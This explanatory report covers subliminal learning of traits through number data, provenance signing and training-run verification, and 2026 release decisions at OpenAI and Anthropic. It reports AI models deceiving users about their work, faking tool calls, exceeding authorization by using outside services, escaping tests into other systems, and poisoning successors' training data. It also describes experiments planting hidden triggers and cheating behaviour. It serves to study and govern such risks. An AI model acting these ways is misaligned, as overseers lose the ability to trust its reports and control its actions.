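Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes a repeat of the main experiment with models that anyone can download. The researchers told one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loved a particular animal, then asked it to continue short lists of numbers. It produced 30,000 answers, from which they discarded any that were not correctly formatted numbers and kept 10,000 of the rest. They trained a second copy, the student, on these lists alone. They trained a control student on numbers from a copy that had no instruction about animals.

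For most of the ten animals, the student named the teacher's favorite more often than the control did. The effect was stronger for politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher that preferred Donald Trump, a student based on Alibaba's Qwen model named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Filtering could not have prevented this, since the training data contained only numbers. Even a statistical classifier trained to tell a teacher's lists from the control's did barely better than guessing.

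The effect varies widely. Ministral hardly showed it, and Qwen student models became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers generated by teacher models that favored those animals.

In the original experiments, a preference for owls passed from a teacher model to a student when both were copies of one base model, but not from a GPT-4.1 teacher to a Qwen student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Telling the teacher that it loves owls shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, which changes its answers about animals and, slightly, its choice of numbers. A student that learns to imitate those numbers learns nearly the same shift, so it favors owls too. A different base model represents owls differently, so imitating the numbers does not produce the same shift.

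Sharing a base model helps a lot but is not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models that differed in known ways. They counted the students whose preference for the teacher's animal was stronger than every control student's.

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
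| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

An automated pipeline often meets the condition for strong transfer, because a company that uses its own models to generate training data may build the new model from the same base as the model that generated the data.

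Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) call the effect fragile in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a training method that uses less compute by leaving a model's parameters unchanged and training a small add-on. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters instead. It also depended on the standing instructions given to the model. One student model mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers with the instructions used in training but in only 13% without them, close to the original model's 9%.

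*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) confirmed part of this. With 25,800 number lists, a student with the smallest possible LoRA add-on named cats 87% of the time, while a student with all its parameters trained did so 3% of the time. But transfer grew with more lists, and Tang and colleagues produced it in a small model without LoRA. The evidence suggests that LoRA strengthens the effect but does not cause it, so a company that uses LoRA for cheap daily updates has more reason to worry.

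More harmful traits can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on its number lists answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. Another teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The chess student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than text, so the effect may be weaker in a pipeline that passes on only text.

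### A sample record

If reading the data cannot reveal such a trait, developers need to know which model wrote the data so that they can examine that model. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026), of the software company JFrog, point out that an ordinary code history shows what changed but not which agent session made the change, or with which model and tools. They propose a signed record that links each change to the sessions behind it and lists the person accountable for it, any reviewers, and the result. The record has separate fields for the model a session requested and the model that ran. The paper describes a design and does not report on its use.

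The record of a trained model also has to cover its data, settings and tests. The table shows a shortened record for one of the translation company's daily models. Each code after "hash" is the start of a file's fingerprint.

| Item | Version | Produced by | Approved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base-4, hash 51ae | Outside supplier | R. Haas |
| Starting point | June 11 model, hash c07d | Training run 162 | J. Lindner |
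| Customer corrections | Set C-163, 40,000 documents | Customers | Grader model G-3 |
| Practice contracts | Set P-31, 12,000 documents | Writer model W-5 | Grader model G-3 |
| Training code | Version 7b21 | Agent session 4417 | M. Okafor |
| Settings | Two passes over the data, random seed 17 | Agent session 4417 | M. Okafor |
| Test results | No serious errors in 3,000 documents | Test program 12 | Automatic gate |
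| Finished model | June 12 model, hash 9f3c | Training run 163 | J. Lindner |

Suppose that on June 20 a lawyer notices that the service softens one supplier's obligations. Staff translate the same contract with older models from the company's registry and find that the fault first appeared in the June 12 model. If every later model also has the fault, each test halves the range they have to search, so they can find the first faulty model among 300 in nine tests.

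The June 12 model's record differs from the previous day's only in the usual new batch of customer corrections and the practice contracts in set P-31. Those contracts never mention the supplier, but they came from W-5. W-5's record shows that it started from Base-4, like the translator, and that the company had trained it on the supplier's contract templates. Staff retrain the June 12 model several times without P-31, and the softening disappears each time.

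Staff then search the records for everything made from P-31 or from a model trained on it. The search returns nine daily models and a new grader, G-4, which was trained on the June 15 model's translations. Without the records, staff would have had no reason to suspect W-5 or G-4, because the 12,000 contracts looked harmless.

### Hashes, signatures and bills of materials

A record is useful only if staff can tell that it belongs to the files they have and that nobody has altered it. The fingerprints in the table come from a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing a single parameter gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a signing tool that lists every file in a model, with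 its hash, in a document called a manifest.

The developer then signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Keeping private keys safe for years is difficult. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, instead issues short-lived keys tied to an account the signer already has and records the signatures in a public log, as *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains.

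Developers can also sign a statement for each step of the work. In the in-toto format, a statement contains the hash of the step's output, the type of claim and the claim itself. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what the statement should contain for a software build, including who ran the build, the instructions, the settings, the environment and the hashes of the inputs. Matching hashes connect the steps, so if an agent replaced P-31 after the grader had approved it, the hash in the training statement would not match the one in the grader's statement.

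These methods began in ordinary software and are now spreading to AI. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents the Open Source Security Foundation's (OpenSSF) common format for signing models. NVIDIA has signed all NVIDIA models in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, which it published. OpenSSF has also worked with Google's model site Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically when developers upload them.

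A bill of materials lists what a product contains. The two main formats for software are SPDX, which has been an international standard since 2021, and CycloneDX, which the standards body Ecma has adopted. CycloneDX and SPDX 3.0 now have fields for AI models and datasets, but *AIBoMGen* (2026) reports that adoption remains limited. It cites a survey in which only about half of respondents were familiar with bills of materials for software.

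### How complete public records are

Outsiders can see what developers record about their models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a program to generate CycloneDX bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The average bill scored 54.3 out of 100 for completeness. Only 39% named a dataset and 25% gave training settings. Almost every bill had a description, but all except 211 of the descriptions were placeholder text. The scores also depend on how well the program finds information, so a bill may omit details that are on the model's page.

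Records of which model another was built from are often missing too. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models and found that 67% had a model card, the page on which developers describe a model. One family, descended from an IBM model, had 147 members over five generations. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), which analyzed more than 800,000 models, found that about 60% had no card or one with no useful information about the model's origin. Many of the remaining cards named only the original ancestor, and the paper estimated that at most about a fifth of all the models had a card naming the immediate parent.

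A record can also look complete but lack a detail that a checker needs. Many people run quantized models, whose parameters have been rounded to save memory. The original developer's signature does not cover the rounded copy. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) asked whether an outsider could repeat the rounding and get an identical file. None of the 198 popular collections they checked recorded enough to do so, partly because the file format has no field for the software environment. In a trial on four collections, they could not reproduce any files of the most commonly used type from the published details alone. When they supplied two missing details, seven of eight files matched exactly.

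A company has more control over its own pipeline than Hugging Face has over its users, so its internal records may be much better. Outsiders cannot check this unless the company shares the records.

### Inferring descent without a record

When a record is missing, investigators can look in the models themselves for signs that one descended from another. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, tested an existing method that compares models' outputs. It identified 146 of the 160 pairs in which one model descended from the other, and wrongly linked one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

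Comparing two models in this way does not show which came first, so Li and colleagues added a third model from the same family. Suppose a parent model has two children, and training moved each child's parameters the same distance in unrelated directions. The lines from the parent to its two children meet at a right angle, while the lines from one child to the parent and to the other child meet at only 45 degrees. The model with the wider angle is therefore probably the parent. Using this test on 176 language models from 16 families, the researchers identified the right parent in 95.3% of decisions, judged against developers' own declarations, which may contain mistakes.

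This test needs the models' parameters, but other methods need only a suspect model's answers. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which two of 50 candidates were related to the suspect model. The method returned a list that included both in 96% of trials and averaged 2.1 names. *Stemma* (2026) also uses only answers, but assumes that nobody has altered the suspect model to evade the test. These methods are useful for finding an undeclared parent but are a poor substitute for a record. The angle test, for example, could show that the translator and W-5 were siblings, but not that W-5 had written the translator's practice contracts.

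### Proving that a training run took place

A developer could also keep a detailed but false record, for example by leaving out a dataset. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets two conditions for checking a declared run. Repeating the run must give the claimed result, and it must be impractical to produce a convincing declaration without doing the run.

Checking a training record by repeating the whole run takes as much computation as the original run. In a method called proof-of-learning, the developer saves the model at intervals, along with the data used in between, and a checker repeats only a few stretches. But *SciCheck* (2026) notes that researchers have since forged logs that pass this check, using less computation than honest training requires.

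The system in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) makes forgery harder by adding a fingerprint of the model's parameters to a signed chain at every update. It also repeats a random 1% of updates to check them. This catches widespread cheating far more reliably than an isolated case. The chance of repeating at least one false update is 95% if there are 300 of them but 1% if there is one. The fingerprints are meant to expose changes that this sampling would miss. In tests, the system detected nearly all insertions, removals and substitutions of data large enough to poison a model. It slowed training by at most 19% on a model with 2 billion parameters, the largest tested. The fast version relies on the developer being unable to tamper with a disguised program that signs the chain, which is a strong assumption about someone who controls the computer.

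Zero-knowledge proofs avoid that assumption. They let a developer prove that every update used the declared data and parameters without revealing either, as *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains. But they are much slower. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, a 7-billion-parameter model would need almost 12 minutes per update, or about two years for 100,000 updates.

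### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows that the holder of a key signed a particular file and that nobody has changed the file since. As Kainan and Hershman point out, it does not show that the claims in the file are true or that the signer included every relevant fact. It also cannot stop someone from deleting the record. Someone who tampers with a model while quantizing it can still produce a valid signature for the result.

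False entries are a practical concern when agents keep the records. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of the July incident at OpenAI that found faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. Software the agents don't control should therefore record what they do, and the agents should not be able to edit the logs.

A name in the "approved by" column may not mean that a second person looked at the work. In Kainan and Hershman's example, the same person is listed as both owner and reviewer. A company can require the owner and reviewer to be different people, but testing what they understood would take something like a comprehension audit.

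Even a complete and accurate record does not show that a model is safe. The release program can block any model with a missing statement, an invalid signature or a hash that doesn't match. It would still have released the June 12 model, because every entry in that model's record was correct.

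## Release decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Someone has to decide whether to use a model, however complete its record is. Chip engineers can base their decisions on proofs and a reference design, while the people who approve a frontier model have test scores that may conflict. Their company also loses revenue while they deliberate. In 2026, OpenAI decided against releasing a finished model, and Anthropic kept one of its strongest models for its own staff.

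### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that GPT-6.1 Astra was expected to be a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. OpenAI canceled the release on September 28.

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the new model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was more deceptive and did not always tell users the truth about what it had or had not done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls scope authorization, because it would push ahead with a task without asking permission and at times turned to outside tools and services even though this might be unsafe. Asked to translate a contract with a missing page, for example, a deceptive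 model might claim to have translated the whole document, while a model that exceeded its authorization might log in to the client's file store to look for the page.

These faults may be connected to the improvement. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Training that rewards finished tasks also rewards getting past obstacles, including missing permissions. A score that measured only completed work could have gone up while the model got worse at respecting limits.

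OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, and Jain announced that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The company ran the tests, set the bar and made the decision itself, while preparing for an expected stock-market listing. A new model would have been especially welcome then, so the decision is fairly good evidence that OpenAI's safety staff can stop a release, but weaker evidence that the bar is high enough. The model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did better on OpenAI's tests but still tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of AISI's simulated runs, though it often believed its tools were returning fabricated results.

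OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited about a month longer than planned for a successor. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. Releasing GPT-6.2 Astra implies that OpenAI judged it good enough in the areas where GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. To tell whether the model had improved or the standard had changed, an outsider would need both models' scores on the same tests, including some that OpenAI had not used while fixing the faults.

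### Checks before internal use

A check at public release comes too late to protect a model's successors if staff have already used the model in their own work. The translation company could refuse to release Tuesday's model after that model's mistakes had already entered the training data for Wednesday's.

Checks that precede public release never apply to some models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2, the internal system that outscored its public models at substituting for researchers. Model 2 could still affect every later model that customers use.

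Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, with each release. Its risk reports are meant to go further, and it expects to publish one every three to six months. The August 2026 report ran to 186 pages and covered internal models up to July 15. According to thezvi, the dangers it covered included a model poisoning its successors' training data and leaving hidden weaknesses in code to help them. Anthropic also disclosed in the report that, in one case, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring. It raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the summer's security incidents.

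OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for models with "high" abilities in a dangerous field, and also during development for models with "critical" ones. In August 2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Because of this uncertainty, it expanded testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

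OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation for Astra and similar models, which can block their internal use. It also isolates the models more strictly, encrypts checkpoints (copies saved during training) and monitors agents' complete runs, including their written reasoning.

Even a check before internal use would have come too late for the July incident, because the models escaped while OpenAI was still testing them, so the company also changed its rules for training. It paused some frontier training for two weeks after the incident while it secured its training systems and strengthened alignment training. It then resumed smaller runs but held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra until the training environment met a higher standard. It restarted a large run on August 28. In September, it again paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing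 that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorization.

Moving a gate earlier prevents more harm but leaves less to examine, because there is no finished model to test before a training run. Engineers can inspect the network settings and the monitoring, and they can forecast the new model's abilities from earlier models, but they cannot find out whether it will lie about its work. A developer therefore still has to test the model before internal use, and again before release because it may have changed by then.

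The two companies disagreed about how much they needed to slow down. Days before OpenAI announced a pause in August, Anthropic insisted that its own safeguards were solid enough to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. Its July 2026 version includes a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains the two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models' overall capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automating research caused the speedup, rather than faster growth in computing power or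 another input.

In its February 2026 risk report, published under an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic made the simpler claim that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Its case rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

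METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people answer such surveys unreliably. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 employees at random and all had answered no, up to 17% of its staff could have thought otherwise, at 95% confidence. The report had also counted one missing answer as a no. Anthropic had not accounted for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research, and so increase the danger, before automating all of it.

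METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. By the time of its review, evaluations of Opus 4.6 had given further evidence of the model's limits, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's report. Someone who approves a low-risk model because of a bad argument is right only by luck, and might approve the next model for the same reason even if that model is dangerous.

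Anthropic put the speedup from AI below a factor of 2 in the public version of its August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the confidential version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from data in the confidential version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

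In its November review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold by then. These judgments are compatible because the threshold concerns the speed of progress, while the risk estimate concerns the harm that particular models might do. The threshold is meant to be crossed while the risk is still low, so that people have time to prepare. They lose that time if they argue over whether progress is just short of the threshold.

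The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. Suppose an estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.3. If nothing else is known, the chance that the true speedup exceeds 2 is about 46%. A company that acts only when its best estimate reaches 2 would carry on as before. One that acts unless it is 95% confident of being below 2 would have acted at an estimate of about

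2 − 1.645 × 0.3 ≈ 1.5.

OpenAI's "cannot rule out" wording follows the more cautious rule. That rule produces more false alarms, but it gives a company a reason to improve its measurements. Under the other rule, vague measurements can delay an alarm.

A doubling of overall progress may also be a late sign. Cotra reasons from the fact that models improve partly through more computing power and partly through better algorithms. Suppose computing power used to supply 40% of the improvement and algorithms 60%. To double the total without faster growth in computing power, algorithms have to contribute 160% of the old total, or about 2.7 times as much as before. Algorithmic progress depends on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and progress follows the square root of their product, the researchers' work has to rise by a factor of 2.7², or about 7.

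Cotra's own range is 4 to 9, and perhaps 10 by now because the easiest ideas are gone. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said their best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, but METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. All these numbers depend on a simple model of research. If that model is roughly right, AI had already transformed researchers' daily work by the time the company's overall pace reached the threshold.

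In early November, Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic had already met it. thezvi notes that the August report also reworded the thresholds. He argues that a company should honor a threshold even when it believes crossing it would be harmless in a particular case, because people always find reasons to make an exception just before a release. He accepts that companies must sometimes be able to relax their rules, since otherwise they would never dare write strict ones. A company could address both concerns by relaxing rules only between releases and only for models it has not yet built.

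### How independent the reviewers are

Outside reviewers depend on the developer for almost everything they examine. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors, can request an external review of a risk report, but it had not requested one for the August report by the time Anthropic published it. METR reviewed parts of that report under separate agreements.

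The terms differed between reviews. METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it when assessing Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, and ran only a few tests of its own. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report. The November review was part of METR's longer study of acceleration at Anthropic.

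| METR's work in 2026 | Evidence | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, ten business days of access to the model | Could review and edit the summary, which METR then approved |
| Misalignment section, October | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions |
| Automated research, November | Internal data, interviews and the confidential risk report | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence on acceleration |

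A reviewer who has only the developer's report can find gaps in its argument but is unlikely to discover facts it leaves out. The November work was much stronger in this respect, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said they protected commercially sensitive details. Publishing a method for accelerating AI research could also increase the danger the review was meant to assess. Both concerns are reasons to keep the evidence from competitors, but a public body could read it in confidence, as the FDA does with manufacturers' change plans. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report and supports a proposal to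 subpoena Anthropic.

Redactions may be less of a problem when the subject is less useful to competitors. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risks from AI agents used inside these companies. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

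Reviews also take time. METR published its judgment of the July 15 models 113 days later, after Anthropic had already introduced Mythos 5.1. The judgment could still influence how Anthropic handled its next models, but it came too late to stop the July models from helping to build them.

Reviewers also need employees who will speak to them frankly. On October 9, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 paper that recommended monitoring models' written reasoning. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

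The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't judge between these accounts without seeing the messages and the policies. A company has legitimate reasons to protect secrets even from an evaluator it has invited. But whichever account is right, the dismissals could make other employees more guarded, because people tend to say less when they are unsure what the rules allow. A developer could reduce this effect by agreeing with the evaluator in advance on what staff may disclose and by letting someone outside the company settle disputes.

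### Proposals to slow the step between models

If reviews take months and new models arrive faster than that, one remedy is to delay the models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines a law that would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would also require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

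The length of the wait is realistic for a serious review, since METR's work at Anthropic lasted 78 days. How much the wait delays the next model depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose that building the next model takes 120 days with the new model's help and 240 days with only the older one. During a 60-day wait, the developer uses the older model and completes work that would have taken 30 days with the new one. The remaining work takes another 90 days, so the next model takes 150 days instead of 120. With a 90-day wait, it takes 165 days.

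A fixed wait slows a fast pipeline proportionally more than a slow one. If the next step would take 30 days with the new model, the developer would instead finish it with the older model in 60 days, just as the wait ended. The proposal therefore has the greatest effect when each model rapidly produces a better one, which is the situation that most worries its supporters. It would have little effect on small, frequent updates, so a developer could avoid the wait by dividing one large improvement into many small ones. To prevent this, the law would have to compare each model with the last one that had completed a review.

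Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario, and colleagues would combine a lag with limits on computing power. A lag gives people time to examine a model but does not restrict how many copies of the older model a developer runs in the meantime. A limit on computing power restricts copies and experiments, and inspectors may be able to check it from chips and electricity use without judging a model's capabilities. But it also restricts harmless work and becomes less effective as developers learn to do more with the same computing power.

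The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, supports slowing AI research only under certain conditions. It examined a July 2026 letter in which over 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research. IFP found that the evidence for rapid automation was stronger than the evidence about its effects. As of August, Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent acceleration, and full automation might only keep progress at its current rate.

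IFP therefore proposes to define in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks. If a developer exceeded one of these thresholds, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to other work, such as new applications, serving existing models to more customers, or safety research. IFP thinks AI could still improve much faster than today under this scheme. It also recommends near-term measures, including funding for the government's AI testing center and technology for checking what data centers are doing. These measures are meant to be worthwhile even if the danger never appears, and to avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage.

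This approach imposes little burden if the thresholds are never reached, so people who doubt the danger should find it acceptable. It also depends on good measurement more than the alternatives do. Anthropic's experience suggests that the developer, its reviewers and outside commentators may disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed, even when some of them have the internal data.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is somewhat convincing for the parts of the plan that require evaluators and lengthy risk assessments, because large developers can afford these more easily than new competitors can. It is less convincing for the waiting period, which would mostly restrict companies with models much stronger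 than everyone else's. A legislator could keep the waiting period and exempt smaller developers from the paperwork.

Competition with China is a harder objection. Suppose a Chinese rival is 90 days behind and does not wait. If each 60-day wait sets an American developer back 30 days, as in the example above, the lead disappears after three models. The rival might also close the gap sooner by stealing a model or training on its outputs.

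IFP proposes lengthening the lead first, through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against theft, and measures to stop rivals from copying models through their outputs. It also wants the United States to use its talks with China to prepare common guidelines and ways to verify compliance. But tighter export controls may make those talks harder, and an agreement would be worth little unless each side could detect the other's hidden training runs. OpenAI likewise supports compatible international rules on when development should slow or stop.

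### What the law requires for internal models

European law is ambiguous about models that a company uses only internally. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models mainly apply to those placed on the market, and Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before that point. Recital 97, which guides interpretation, would also exempt a company's own model when it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk, the category for the most capable ones, should always meet the relevant duties. A developer could argue that research with an unreleased model is exempt, but a regulator could reply that the research is essential to the products that follow.

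This question became a practical one after agents escaped from tests and reached other companies' systems. The Next Web reported in October that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers think the research exemption covers such tests. But the EU's voluntary code of practice asks developers of the most capable models to assess risks during development too.

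California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train the largest models to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally gets around human oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, which is small for a company with billions in revenue. The law also requires a public report on each new model, but only when the developer makes the model available to others.

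OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with both laws, and leaves internal practices that go beyond them to the company's Preparedness Framework. The evaluation that can block a model from internal use at OpenAI and Anthropic's acceleration threshold are therefore largely the companies' own rules. California requires a developer to explain how it decides whether to use a model extensively inside the company, but the developer does not need the state's permission for that use.
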